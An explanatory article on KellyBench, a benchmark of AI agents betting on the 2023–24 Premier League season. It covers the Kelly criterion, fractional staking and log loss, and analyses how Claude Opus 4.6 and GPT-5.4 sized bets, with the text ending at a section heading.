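# How AI agents sized their bets in KellyBench, and why some went bankrupt

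## How KellyBench works and what the Kelly criterion prescribes

KellyBench tests how AI agents manage money across a long series of bets. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that runs programs and calls tools on its own for hundreds of steps. Each agent starts with a bankroll (the money it has left to bet with) of £220. It works through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English football, and is told to grow the bankroll as much as possible over the long term. General Reasoning, a London start-up, published KellyBench in April 2026, and Ars Technica covered it at the time in *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026).

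KellyBench is named after the Kelly criterion, a rule that John Kelly published in 1956 for deciding how much of a bankroll to stake on a bet. An agent in this test must also decide what to bet on. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, point out that a forecaster who is more accurate than the public on average can still go broke by misjudging the advantage on some bets and staking too much on them. They also wanted a setting that changes during the test. Most tests of language models set a well-specified task in an unchanging world, whereas football teams gain and lose players, and a model fitted to past seasons can become outdated.

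### The matchday cycle

A matchday in KellyBench is a calendar date with at least one match on it. The season has 120 of them, for 380 matches. On each one the agent goes through the same loop:

1. It calls a tool that lists the day's fixtures with bookmakers' odds from close to kick-off.
2. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer with Python and the usual statistics libraries, where it can build forecasting models and write code to choose bets.
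3. It places bets on any of five results: home win, draw, away win, over 2.5 goals or under 2.5 goals. (Over 2.5 means three goals or more, so there are no ties.)
4. It calls a tool that settles the bets, updates the bankroll and moves the simulation to the next date.
5. It receives the new results and player statistics as files, which it can use to fit its forecasting model again.

An agent may place several bets on one match, and each stake can be any positive amount up to its current bankroll. The simulation does not move on until the agent has placed at least one bet. Grady and colleagues added this rule so that agents would keep working on their models instead of sitting out the season, but an agent can satisfy it with a penny bet, a token stake that risks almost nothing. An agent that decided on the first day that it could not beat the bookmakers could bet one penny on each of 120 matchdays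 and lose at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of its starting bankroll.

The agents' historical data include match records going back to the 1993–94 season, with shots, fouls, corners and cards from 2000–01 and several bookmakers' odds from 2002–03. A second dataset covers individual players in the big European leagues and cups from 2008, including line-ups, minutes, tackles and, where available, expected goals (an estimate of how many goals a player's chances were worth). The agents lack some of the information already in the odds. Closing odds can reflect a late injury or a surprising line-up, but the agents do not see the day's line-ups before they bet. They also have no tracking data on player positions and no data on set pieces.

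The season is over, so its results may be in the models' training data. Grady and colleagues therefore told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy and not to bet on intuition, warning that violations would lead to a ban and the loss of the whole bankroll. They also blocked the sandbox's internet access. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew the score of the season's opening match but had to rely on a model instead. Grady and colleagues read the agents' records and saw no sign that any agent had used such knowledge to win bets.

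A full season takes an agent 500 to 1,000 tool calls, more text than it can comfortably keep in view at once, so the software around the model condenses the earlier history as it goes. One run, meaning one complete attempt at the season by one model, costs roughly $2,000 for a model of GPT-5.4's class. (Grady and colleagues call a run a "seed".)

### Odds and the bookmaker's margin

KellyBench quotes decimal odds, which state what a winning bet returns per £1 staked, with the stake included. At odds of 2.10, a winning £10 bet returns £21, a profit of £11. One divided by the odds is the implied probability, the chance of winning at which the bet would break even. Take an invented match:

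| Result | Decimal odds | Implied probability | After removing the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 2.10 | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Draw | 3.30 | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| Away win | 3.65 | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| Total | | 105.3% | 100% |

Exactly one of these results must happen, so their true probabilities add up to 100%. The extra 5.3% is the bookmaker's margin, which is close to the margin in the odds that Grady and colleagues used. The bookmakers they looked at had margins from 2% to 7%. Dividing each implied probability by 1.053 gives roughly the probability that the bookmaker assigns to that result.

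If those estimates are right, a £1 bet on the home team has a 45.2% chance of returning £2.10, so it returns 95p on average. The other two bets have the same average return. A bettor with no information beyond the odds therefore loses an average of about 5p per £1 staked, whichever outcome they bet on. If they stake 5% of their current bankroll once on each of 120 matchdays, they should expect to finish about 26% down.

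A bettor's edge is the average profit per £1 staked, calculated as the bettor's stated probability of winning times the decimal odds, minus one. An agent that gives the home team a 55% chance in this match claims an edge of 0.55 × 2.10 − 1, or 15.5%. The actual edge depends on how accurate the 55% is. Being slightly more accurate than the bookmaker is not enough to profit, because the margin means the home team has to win more than 47.6% of the time, not 45.2%, for a bet on it to make money.

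### The Kelly formula

If the 55% is right, a bettor who cares only about average winnings should stake as much as possible. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) uses a biased coin to show why almost nobody should do this. With the numbers above, staking everything ten times in a row multiplies the bankroll by 4.2 on average, but that average comes entirely from the 0.25% of cases in which all ten bets win, and in all other cases the bettor is left with nothing. Staking the minimum every time minimizes the risk of going broke but earns almost nothing.

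Kelly's answer lies in between. Write p for the probability of winning, r for the decimal odds minus one (the profit per £1 on a winning bet) and f for the share of the bankroll at stake. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + rf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because the results multiply, the natural thing to track is the logarithm of the bankroll, which turns the multiplications into additions. Over many similar bets, the average gain in the logarithm per bet settles near

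g(f) = p log(1 + rf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is the expected logarithm of growth, and the Kelly criterion picks the f that makes it largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives pr/(1 + rf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Multiplying out, most of the terms cancel and leave

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

The top of the fraction is the edge, so the rule divides the edge by the net odds. For the home team at 2.10, r is 1.10 and f is (0.605 − 0.45)/1.10, or 14.1% of the bankroll, which is £31 on £220. A longshot with the same 15.5% edge at odds of 8.00 would get only 2.2%, since it loses far more often. If the edge is zero or negative, the right stake is nothing, which in KellyBench means a penny bet. Blackjack players similarly make small "waiting bets" to keep their seats between good hands. Thorp shows that these leave the best stake on the good hands unchanged, provided their size is fixed and does not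 rise with the main bets.

According to Thorp, the bankroll eventually exceeds any given amount if g(f) is above zero and shrinks towards zero if g(f) is below zero. He also says that, given enough bets, a Kelly bettor ends up ahead of anyone using an essentially different strategy. That can take far more bets than the few hundred, at most, in one football season. With a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll, and after 10,000 flips its lead over a 1% stake is still only half a standard deviation.

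The formula also assumes one bet at a time. Staking 14.1% on each of ten Saturday fixtures would require 141% of the bankroll. Thorp shows that when two independent bets are placed together, each stake should be slightly smaller than it would be alone. The reduction grows with the number and size of the bets. Bets on the same match need a different calculation, because a home win and a draw cannot both happen.

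### What the agents' reward measures

Grady and colleagues score each matchday by the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, log(W after / W before). When these scores are added up over the season, the intermediate bankrolls cancel, leaving the log of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one. The Kelly criterion maximises the expected value of this quantity, so an agent that knew the true probabilities and wanted the highest expected reward would stake by Kelly.

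The logarithmic reward depends on the proportional change in the bankroll. Doubling £220 gives a reward of +0.69, and halving it gives −0.69. Falling to £22 gives −2.3, and falling to £2.20 gives −4.6. As the bankroll approaches zero, the reward goes to minus infinity, and an agent with nothing left to bet cannot recover. The Kelly formula therefore never stakes the whole bankroll on anything less than a certainty. So an agent that follows it should avoid ruin, meaning a final bankroll of zero, even with bad forecasts, as long as its stakes on any one day total less than its bankroll. Disqualification aside, a KellyBench bankroll reaches exactly zero only when an agent stakes all of it and every bet loses.

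How fast a Kelly bettor's money grows depends on a comparison with the market, meaning the probabilities in the bookmakers' odds. Grady and colleagues give the result in a compact form. Let p* be the true probabilities, q the market's and p the bettor's. With fair odds, meaning odds without a margin, expected log growth is

g = D(p* ‖ q) − D(p* ‖ p),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they agree. The bankroll grows only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's.

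A bettor who follows the Kelly criterion can lose money on favorable bets by overestimating the chance of winning. Suppose the true chance of over 2.5 goals is 55% and the market odds imply 50%. A bettor who estimates 58% gains about 0.3% per bet, while one who estimates 62% loses about 0.5% per bet, despite being right that the market has set the chance too low. The 62% estimate calls for a stake of 24% of the bankroll, but the true chance justifies only 10%.

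The bookmaker's margin makes it harder still to profit. A 5.3% margin lowers fair odds of 2.00 to about 1.90, which cuts the edge of a bettor who knows the true probability is 55% from 10% to about 4.5%. A real bettor can at least decline bets where the margin removes the whole edge.

### Why Thorp and Benter staked less

Professional gamblers who use the Kelly criterion mostly stake a fixed fraction of what it prescribes, such as a half or a quarter, which is called fractional Kelly. For a bet on the home team at odds of 2.10, quarter Kelly is 3.5% of the bankroll, or £7.75 on £220.

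One reason to bet less than full Kelly is comfort, since the bankroll swings widely even when the bettor's probabilities are perfect. By Thorp's approximation, a full Kelly bettor has a one in two chance of seeing the bankroll fall to half its starting value at some point. That chance drops to one in eight at half Kelly and under 1% at quarter Kelly. The loss of growth is modest at first. Half Kelly keeps three quarters of the full growth rate, and quarter Kelly keeps about 44%.

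The other reason, which matters more for KellyBench, is that nobody knows the true probability of a home win, and betting too much reduces growth more than betting too little. Staking twice the Kelly amount brings growth down to about zero, the same as not betting, while staking half the Kelly amount gives up only a quarter of the growth. Bettors who overestimate their edge will bet too much if they stake full Kelly. If the real edge is half their estimate, the full Kelly stake is double what it should be, and a half Kelly stake is exactly right. Thorp adds that estimates of an advantage in the stock market are more likely to be too high than too low, and advises bettors to assume that the true figure is below their estimate.

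The table below shows both effects for a bettor who takes the hypothetical home bet 100 times, each time believing it has a 55% chance of winning. The last two columns give the approximate median final bankroll, starting from £220.

| Stake | Share of bankroll | If 55% is right | If the market's 45.2% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 3.5% | £355 | £172 |
| Half Kelly | 7.0% | £498 | £117 |
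| Full Kelly | 14.1% | £655 | £36 |
| Double Kelly | 28.2% | £210 | 59p |

No row in the last column shows a profit. If the bettor has no real edge, staking a smaller fraction slows the loss, but only staking nothing prevents it.

Thorp took this cautious approach when he tested a sports betting system in 1994. Over 101 betting days, a $50,000 bankroll earned a $123,000 profit, with a typical expected edge of about 6% per bet. He sized the bets by the Kelly criterion but deliberately kept the model's estimates of the edge on the low side, because overbetting costs much more than underbetting.

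Bill Benter built a computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong. According to Grady and colleagues, he didn't rely on the model's probabilities alone but blended them with those implied by the public's betting, and bet only when the blended probabilities still differed from the public's. He then staked a fraction of the Kelly amount to allow for the remaining errors. His large bets also moved the odds, which further limited their size. In KellyBench, bets don't move the odds, so an agent can stake its whole bankroll at the quoted odds.

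### Results for the five models

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the season five times, at high or maximum reasoning settings. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two from Chinese companies, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Their main results show the £220 bankroll as £100,000, so £1 in the simulation appears as about £455, but percentages are unchanged. Returns in the table are changes in the bankroll over the whole season, not profit per £1 staked.

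| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Average bets | Log loss minus market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 360 | +0.068 |
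| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 178 | +0.080 |

Every model lost money on average, and three of the 25 runs made a profit. None of the averages comes near the 0.5% that a season of penny bets would have cost at most. (GPT-5.4's 115 bets are fewer than the 120 that the one-bet rule demands of a full season, so the count presumably leaves out some token bets.)

Average return penalises ruin less than the logarithmic reward the agents were meant to maximise. A ruined run counts as −100% in an average of returns, and a good run can partly offset it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's profitable run does. With the logarithmic reward, a single ruined run makes the average minus infinity. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have a finite average on that measure, so the other three can't be ranked against each other.

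The last column shows the gap between forecasts, measured as the agent's log loss minus the market's. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better and confident errors are penalized heavily. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one who gave it 1% scores 4.6. A positive gap means the agent's probabilities were worse than the market's. At fair odds, which include no bookmaker's margin, the gap is also a full-Kelly bettor's growth rate with the sign reversed, so a bettor with a gap of +0.016 loses about 1.6% of the bankroll per bet, and one with a gap of +0.080 loses about 8%.

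Grady and colleagues computed the gap only on bets the agents placed. An agent looking for an edge bets when its own probability is well above the market's, so its overestimates are more likely to lead to bets than its underestimates. Across all matches, the forecasts may have been closer to the market's than these figures suggest. But only the matches the agents bet on affected the bankroll, and on those all five models' forecasts were worse than the odds they bet against.

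Grady and colleagues conclude that weak forecasts were the main cause of the losses and that poor risk management often made them worse. The table fits that conclusion. Models with larger gaps lost more, although five runs on a single shared season can rank them only loosely. The number of bets explains much less, since Kimi K2.5 placed fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 and lost eight times as much. Most of the agents had tested their strategies on past seasons before betting, and many of those tests showed a profit. When an agent used the Kelly formula, it turned that kind of estimate into a stake whether or not the estimated edge was real.

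## Claude Opus 4.6: quarter-Kelly stakes on wrong probabilities

Claude Opus 4.6 followed the Kelly criterion more closely than any other model in KellyBench. Its betting scripts generally bet 15% to 25% of the stake the formula gave, and none of its five runs went broke. It still lost 11.2% on average, because the probabilities it put into the formula were often wrong.

### Burnley v Manchester City

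On 11 August 2023 Burnley, newly promoted from the second division, played at home against Manchester City, the reigning champions. It was the only match that day. Opus had already trained a forecasting model on ten seasons of data, using gradient boosting and a random forest, two methods that combine the predictions of many decision trees. A second script looked for bets on which the model's probabilities implied an edge and sized them at a quarter of the Kelly stake. Grady and colleagues reproduce the log of that matchday. Opus placed three bets from its £220 bankroll:

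| Bet | Odds | Model's probability | Claimed edge | Full Kelly | Quarter Kelly | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 8.00 | 40.1% | 221% | 31.5% | 7.9% (£17.35) | £17 |
| Draw | 5.50 | 26.9% | 48% | 10.7% | 2.7% (£5.86) | £6 |
| Under 2.5 goals | 2.20 | 49.5% | 9% | 7.4% | 1.9% (£4.08) | £5 |

At odds of 8.00, a winning £1 bet makes a £7 profit, so the Kelly stake on Burnley is (7 × 0.401 − 0.599)/7, or 31.5% of the bankroll. A quarter of that is £17.35, and Opus staked £17. The draw stake also matches the formula to the nearest pound.

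The £5 bet on under 2.5 goals is about £1 too high, probably because Opus's scripts set a minimum stake of £2 to £5. According to Grady and colleagues, this minimum dominated Opus's staking. It raised the bets with the smallest claimed edges, where the formula gave a stake below the minimum. As the bankroll shrank, a £5 minimum also became a larger share of it, rising from 2.3% of £220 to 3.7% of £135. Much of Opus's betting was therefore closer to flat staking, the same sum on every bet, than its use of the Kelly formula suggests.

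Manchester City won 3–0. All three bets lost, £28 in total, and the bankroll fell to £192.

Grady and colleagues label this example Opus's "best seed" and give its return as −0.2%, but Opus's best run made 21.5%. The example's figures match those of another run, which lost £28 on the first day and finished 0.3% down. The label may be left over from the first release of KellyBench, which had only three runs per model. Developments Today's *A new benchmark puts model reasoning into an unforgiving setting* reported at the time that one Opus run had nearly broken even. That run was probably the best of the three.

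### The same bets at the market's probabilities

The odds on the three results imply probabilities that add up to 105.9%. Removing the margin leaves an 11.8% chance of a Burnley win, 17.2% for a draw and 71.0% for a City win. At 11.8%, the edge on Burnley is 0.118 × 8 − 1, or about −5.5%. The edge on the draw is the same and the edge on under 2.5 goals is −5.1%, so the right stake on all three bets is zero.

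Opus's model gave Burnley, the home side, a 40% chance of winning and put the chance of a draw at 27%. Those figures would suit a match between two average teams (about 26% of Premier League matches have historically ended in draws), but the model had hardly taken into account that the visitors were the champions. Opus later came to the same view, concluding that the general frequency of home wins was dominating its model. The forecast is better evidence against the model than Burnley's defeat, because the model itself gave Burnley a 60% chance of not winning, and one defeat does not prove the market right.

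If the market was right, the cost of the Burnley bet depends heavily on the stake. The last column of this table shows how likely a Burnley win would have to be for each stake to leave expected log wealth unchanged.

| Stake on Burnley | Amount | Change in expected log wealth at 11.8% | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 Kelly | £10.41 | −0.009 | 14.5% |
| Opus's stake | £17.00 | −0.020 | 15.7% |
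| Half Kelly | £34.70 | −0.064 | 18.7% |
| Full Kelly | £69.39 | −0.197 | 24.5% |

Opus's bet hurt long-run growth as much as giving away 2% of the bankroll, and a full Kelly bet would have hurt it as much as giving away 18%. The average loss in money is small in both cases, only 94p on Opus's £17. Most of the harm comes from risk, which rises roughly with the square of the stake, so betting a quarter of the Kelly amount avoided about nine tenths of it. The bet was still a bad one, because at a win probability of 11.8% any stake lowers expected log wealth.

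### Quarter Kelly as a blend with the odds

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that staking a fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to staking the full amount on a less confident forecast. If λ is the fraction, p the bettor's probability and m the probability implied by the odds, the equivalent forecast is

λp + (1 − λ)m.

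Quarter Kelly therefore gives the bettor's own model a weight of 25% and the odds a weight of 75%. For Burnley, m is 12.5% (with the margin still included), so Opus staked what a full-Kelly bettor would stake at a probability of 19.4%. That is much more sensible than its model's 40.1%, but still far above 11.8%.

The formula also implies that a fractional Kelly bettor makes every bet a full Kelly bettor would, but with smaller stakes. If p is above m, the blend is above m too, however small λ is.

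Removing the margin before blending with the same weights, and only then looking for an edge, gives a 44.7% chance of under 2.5 goals. This is less than the 45.5% needed to break even at odds of 2.20, so there would be no bet. Burnley's chance becomes 18.9%, which still calls for a stake of about £16, because the model was so far from the market that even a 25% weight produced a large false edge.

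Beygelzimer and colleagues interpret the weight as a comparison of evidence. Under their assumptions, a quarter is right for bettors who think the market draws on three times as many relevant observations as they do. Using a single fraction for all bets assumes that this ratio holds for every match, which is hard to believe. Opus's model had plenty of recent data on Manchester City but no top-flight match for Burnley since the 2021–22 season, so it deserved less weight on Burnley than on an established team.

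### What the literature advises for uncertain probabilities

The Kelly formula treats an estimated probability as the true one. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show that bettors do better on new bets if they reduce the stake to allow for uncertainty in the estimate. This holds even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence, as the forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* explains.

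The reason is easiest to see in a setting from *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), with small bets at even odds on events whose chance is close to 50%. Let the true chance be 0.5 + d and the bettor's estimate 0.5 + e. Full Kelly stakes 2e of the bankroll. A bettor who stakes a fraction k of that has expected log growth per bet of approximately

2ke(2d − ke).

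The bankroll grows only if ke is less than 2d. With quarter Kelly, the estimated advantage must therefore be less than eight times the true one, compared with less than twice for full Kelly.

Now suppose the estimate is right on average but has random errors with variance s². Averaging the growth formula over those errors, and assuming that the bettor backs the other side whenever e is negative, gives a best fraction of

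k = d² / (d² + s²).

Half Kelly is best if the typical error is as large as the advantage, and quarter Kelly is best if the error is about 1.7 times the advantage. Both results assume unbiased estimates. Chu, Wu and Swartz note in *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster* that bettors often overestimate their chance of winning. In every case they studied, their modified stakes were smaller than the original Kelly stakes, though how much smaller depended strongly on how they chose to penalize errors.

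*Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful comparison with Opus. Uhrín and colleagues tested staking rules on 32,000 football matches from leagues around the world, using a forecasting model whose log loss was about 0.013 worse than the bookmaker's, close to the gap of 0.016 that Grady and colleagues measured for Opus. They tuned each rule on one part of the data, then ran it 1,000 times through the rest, reshuffling the matches each time. Full Kelly lost practically everything in every run, while fractional Kelly never led to ruin and produced a median final bankroll ten times the starting one.

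This doesn't necessarily show that fractional Kelly can make money from a bad model. Uhrín and colleagues measured their gap over all matches, whereas Opus's gap covers only the bets it placed. Their model could therefore be worse than the bookmaker overall and still find real edges on some of the matches it bet on. Their odds were also easier to beat than KellyBench's, because they used opening prices with a margin of only about 3%. They chose the fraction by its results on earlier matches, and they say that in some settings no staking rule can make a profit.

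They also tested robust Kelly, a more cautious rule that assumes each probability could be wrong by up to a set percentage and chooses the stakes that do best in the worst case. In football, its median bankroll grew only about sixfold, but its lowest point in any run was 28% of the starting bankroll, against 3% for fractional Kelly. In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017), a robust approach earned the highest returns of the methods tested while staking much less than standard Kelly. Robust Kelly would not easily have stopped the Burnley bet, because Opus would have had to allow for a 69% error in its 40.1% estimate to bring it below the break-even 12.5%.

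### Several bets on one match

Opus calculated each of its three stakes separately, ignoring the other two. The standard alternative, described by Uhrín and colleagues, is to list every possible result, work out what the whole set of bets would return under each, and choose all the stakes together to maximise expected log wealth.

With Opus's own probabilities, doing this for the home win and the draw raises the full Kelly stakes from 31.5% to 34.1% on Burnley and from 10.7% to 18.2% on the draw. The stakes rise because each bet partly insures the other, since a draw would pay out when the bet on Burnley lost. At quarter Kelly, the two stakes would total about £29 instead of £23. These larger stakes would have lost more money that day, because the more accurate calculation would still have used the same wrong probabilities.

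Bets on the draw and on under 2.5 goals, by contrast, usually win together, as when a match ends 0–0 or 1–1, so sizing them separately stakes too much on what is largely the same event. Correcting this requires a probability for each combination of outcomes, such as a draw with fewer than three goals. A model that forecasts each team's goals can provide these probabilities, which can't be derived from separate forecasts of the result and the goal total.

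### The five runs

Opus's five standard runs returned +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8%, −44.7% and, judging from the average, about −19%. (Grady and colleagues also tried giving Opus research papers, different software and the experts' checklist.) Opus meaningfully changed its approach during the season in two of the five runs and kept the same procedure throughout in the other three, including the profitable one.

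That profitable run averaged the forecasts of a random forest and a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for probabilities. It staked quarter Kelly, up to 8% of the bankroll per bet. Before the season, its test on past matches had shown a return of 9,858%, which would turn £220 into about £21,900. The cause was data leakage, the use of information a real forecaster would not have had. Opus had adjusted the model's probabilities using the whole training set, including the results of the matches it then used to test the strategy.

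Grady and colleagues credit the profit to conservative sizing, but the run must also have had some real edges or some luck, and a backtest with leaked results can't show which. The 8% limit was not especially strict. On a £220 bankroll it would have allowed the £17 bet on Burnley, since 8% of £220 is £17.60.

The near-breakeven run began with the three losing bets on Burnley v Manchester City. Opus found that its model relied too much on the general rate of home wins and had no edge over the bookmakers' final odds. It switched to a model that forecast goals using the Poisson distribution, a common choice for counts of rare events. It then adjusted the new model's probabilities towards the bookmaker's, much as Benter blended a model with the public's odds. The bankroll fell as low as £135, then recovered to £219.

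Grady and colleagues call this the most impressive self-correction in the benchmark. The new method addressed the actual fault by moving the probabilities closer to the market's instead of only reducing the stakes. The 62% recovery is weaker evidence that the method worked, because some of the gain was probably luck. Forecasts close to the odds should produce few large edges, and no model in the test showed a reliable advantage over the market.

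Another run lowered its Kelly fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after several drawdowns (falls from the bankroll's highest point). A Kelly bettor's stakes already shrink with the bankroll, but this change also reduced the share of the bankroll at risk. In Beygelzimer and colleagues' terms, Opus cut the weight on its own model from 25% to 15%, a reasonable response to evidence that the model was overconfident. At the new fraction, a bet like the one on Burnley would reduce expected log wealth by less than half as much. But the forecasts were the same, and by elimination this run lost at least 13.8%. Across all five models, runs that kept adapting lost less on average, but Opus's results are too few and too mixed to show the same.

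In the run that lost 13.8%, Opus 4.6 found in its backtest that betting on draws with an estimated edge above 20% had returned a profit of 15.4%, but it then bet on only ten draws all season. Grady and colleagues treat this as a failure to act on a finding. Following the rule more often might not have helped, though, because the 2023–24 season had 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97.

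### Doubted bets on promoted teams

Opus often noticed that the edge its model found on a promoted team was probably false, but placed the bet anyway. In several runs it identified errors in its forecasts for Burnley, Luton Town and Sheffield United, the three clubs promoted that year. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the Premier League data contained no Luton matches. For one Burnley match, Opus reasoned that the edge was implausible given the team's players, but that it should follow the model because that was its framework.

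The instruction not to bet on intuition may have encouraged this, since skipping a bet because it looked wrong could have counted as a violation. But Opus could still have changed its rules, for example by giving the odds more weight for teams with little recent data, or by excluding promoted teams until they had played a certain number of matches.

Opus also recognised a circularity in its betting but did not fix it. Some of its models used the bookmakers' odds as inputs, and its scripts then looked for bets by comparing the resulting probabilities with those same odds. The odds are a reasonable input because they contain information that the agents lacked. But when a model already uses the odds, its probabilities may differ from them mostly because of its own errors, and the scripts counted every large enough difference as an edge. At any given odds, the Kelly formula then put the largest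 stakes on the largest differences.

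## GPT-5.4: fixed-percentage stakes and a retreat to penny bets

GPT-5.4 had the best average return of the five models, −7.9%, and like Claude Opus 4.6, it never went broke. It discussed the Kelly criterion at length in its reasoning but did not use it to size its bets in any of its five runs. Grady and colleagues report that it instead staked a fixed percentage of its current bankroll on every bet, between 4% and 8% depending on the run. Its best run gained 34.1%, its worst lost 32.9%, and the other three lost about 14% on average.

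GPT-5.4 did more work per season than any other model, averaging 848 tool calls per run against 564 for Opus. Most of that work went into forecasting. In three runs, it also retrained its model on new results during the season.

### What a fixed percentage leaves out

The Kelly formula divides the edge by the net odds to set the stake, whereas fixed-percentage staking uses neither. A bettor may still use the estimated edge to decide whether to bet, but the stake is the same for a 2% edge as for a 20% edge, and for a favourite as for a longshot.

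The table shows how likely a bet must be to win for an 8% stake at different odds. The bankroll grows in the long run if the chance of winning is above the figure in the third column. At the figure in the last column, 8% is the full Kelly stake.

| Decimal odds | Chance needed to break even on average | Chance needed for long-run growth at 8% | Chance at which 8% is full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
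| 1.33 | 75.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| 2.10 | 47.6% | 49.7% | 51.8% |
| 5.00 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 26.4% |
| 10.00 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 17.2% |

An 8% stake is justified by an edge of 2.6% at odds of 1.33, but requires an edge of 72% at 10.00. If the market's probabilities are right, an 8% bet at 10.00 reduces expected log wealth about three times as much as one at 2.10. The stake can be too large even when the bettor has an edge. A team with a true 49% chance of winning at odds of 2.10 offers an edge of about 3%, but 8% is three times the Kelly stake, so repeatedly making this bet will shrink the bankroll.

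Ignoring the edge when sizing a bet has an advantage, since nobody knows the edge exactly and an overconfident forecast can't inflate the stake. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 90%, the market puts it at 50%, and the true chance is 60%. At fair odds of 2.00, the bet has a real edge of 20%. Full Kelly would stake 80% of the bankroll and lose about 25% per bet in the long run, while a fixed 8% stake would gain about 1.3% and quarter Kelly about 2%.

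The bettor does know the odds exactly, however. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) tests a simple rule that uses them, fixed-payout staking. The bettor stakes in inverse proportion to the odds, so that every winning bet returns the same amount. If a bet at 2.10 gets 8% of the bankroll, one at 10.00 gets 1.7%. Kelly staking would put even less on the second bet, about 1%, if the bettor claimed the same edge on both.

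Uhrín and colleagues compared a fixed-fraction rule with Kelly on Korean horse races, using a model that was more accurate than the betting public. The rule staked a set share of the bankroll, tuned on earlier races, on whichever horse had the highest expected return. Despite the model's advantage, the rule's median final bankroll was 0.86 times the starting one, against 4.11 for full Kelly and 3.39 for fractional Kelly. The bankroll fell below 0.01% of its starting value in 36% of simulations with this rule and in none with fractional Kelly. This kind of rule does worse in horse racing than in football, because the horse with the highest expected return is often an extreme longshot, and the odds in this dataset went up to 931.

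### The run that retreated to penny bets

In one run, GPT-5.4 made about 160 tool calls before placing its first bet. It built logistic regressions from teams' recent form and their Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with defeats. It tested them with walk-forward validation, repeatedly fitting a model to earlier matches and scoring it on later ones. The model's log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the closing odds' 0.971. GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the market and placed £0.01 bets on 60% of matchdays.

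The model's forecasts were nearly as accurate as the market's. Giving a home win, a draw and an away win equal chances would score 1.099, and the model achieved nearly 98% of the market's improvement on that score. The remaining gap of 0.003 may be too small to show which forecaster was better. But GPT-5.4 had no evidence that its model was ahead of the market at all, let alone by enough to cover the margin.

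The Kelly stake for a bettor with no edge is zero, and penny bets are about as close to that as the one-bet rule allows. Over 72 matchdays (60% of 120), they could lose at most 72p, or 0.3% of the starting bankroll. If GPT-5.4 had instead kept betting once on each of those matchdays at odds of 2.10, and the market's probabilities were correct, it would typically have lost about 19% of its bankroll with 4% stakes and about 42% with 8% stakes.

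Grady and colleagues also say that GPT-5.4 made this change because of its realised performance and kept to penny bets for the rest of the season. That would put the change at around matchday 49. Any losses beyond 72p came before then.

They say the retreat gave up any upside. It is hard to say how much upside there was, because average log loss does not show whether a model can find profitable bets. In the example from Gu and colleagues, the forecaster who says 90% is much less accurate than the market, but the event is still underpriced and a modest bet on it makes money. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows more generally that an inferior model can profit in a partly inefficient market. It helps if the model's errors differ from the market's, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

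GPT-5.4 built a model that would tend to agree with the market. For promoted teams, it added a feature measuring how many of a team's last twenty matches had been in the second division, which in effect left the forecast to the odds. Grady and colleagues also describe a GPT-5.4 run whose model ignored the names of teams it had not seen before, using the odds in place of the missing history. Both are sensible ways to avoid the false edges that Opus found on Burnley, but they are also unlikely to find a real edge on promoted or unfamiliar teams.

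The strongest evidence that GPT-5.4 might have given up too early comes from the basketball tests by Uhrín and colleagues. Their model's log loss was about 0.015 worse than that of the bookmaker's closing odds, a larger deficit than GPT-5.4 had measured, yet tuned fractional Kelly grew the median bankroll to 2.4 times its starting value. But they had 16,000 games, and the bookmaker's margin was 3.8%. Even if only a quarter of those games were in the test, the bankroll grew by about 10% per 380 games.

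The possible gain from continuing was therefore modest. With a real edge of 2% on all 72 matchdays at odds of 2.10, full Kelly would have added a little over 1% to the bankroll. With a 5% edge, it would have added about 8%. If there was no edge, GPT-5.4's usual stakes would probably have lost 19% or more, so the retreat looks like the degree of caution that Kelly betting requires. The retreat also didn't have to be permanent, because KellyBench supplies every result whether or not the agent has bet on it. An agent can keep scoring its forecasts without betting and return to larger stakes if they improve. The human quant in the same study was also selective, placing 39 bets all season.

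### The +34.1% run and a bet at odds of 10.0

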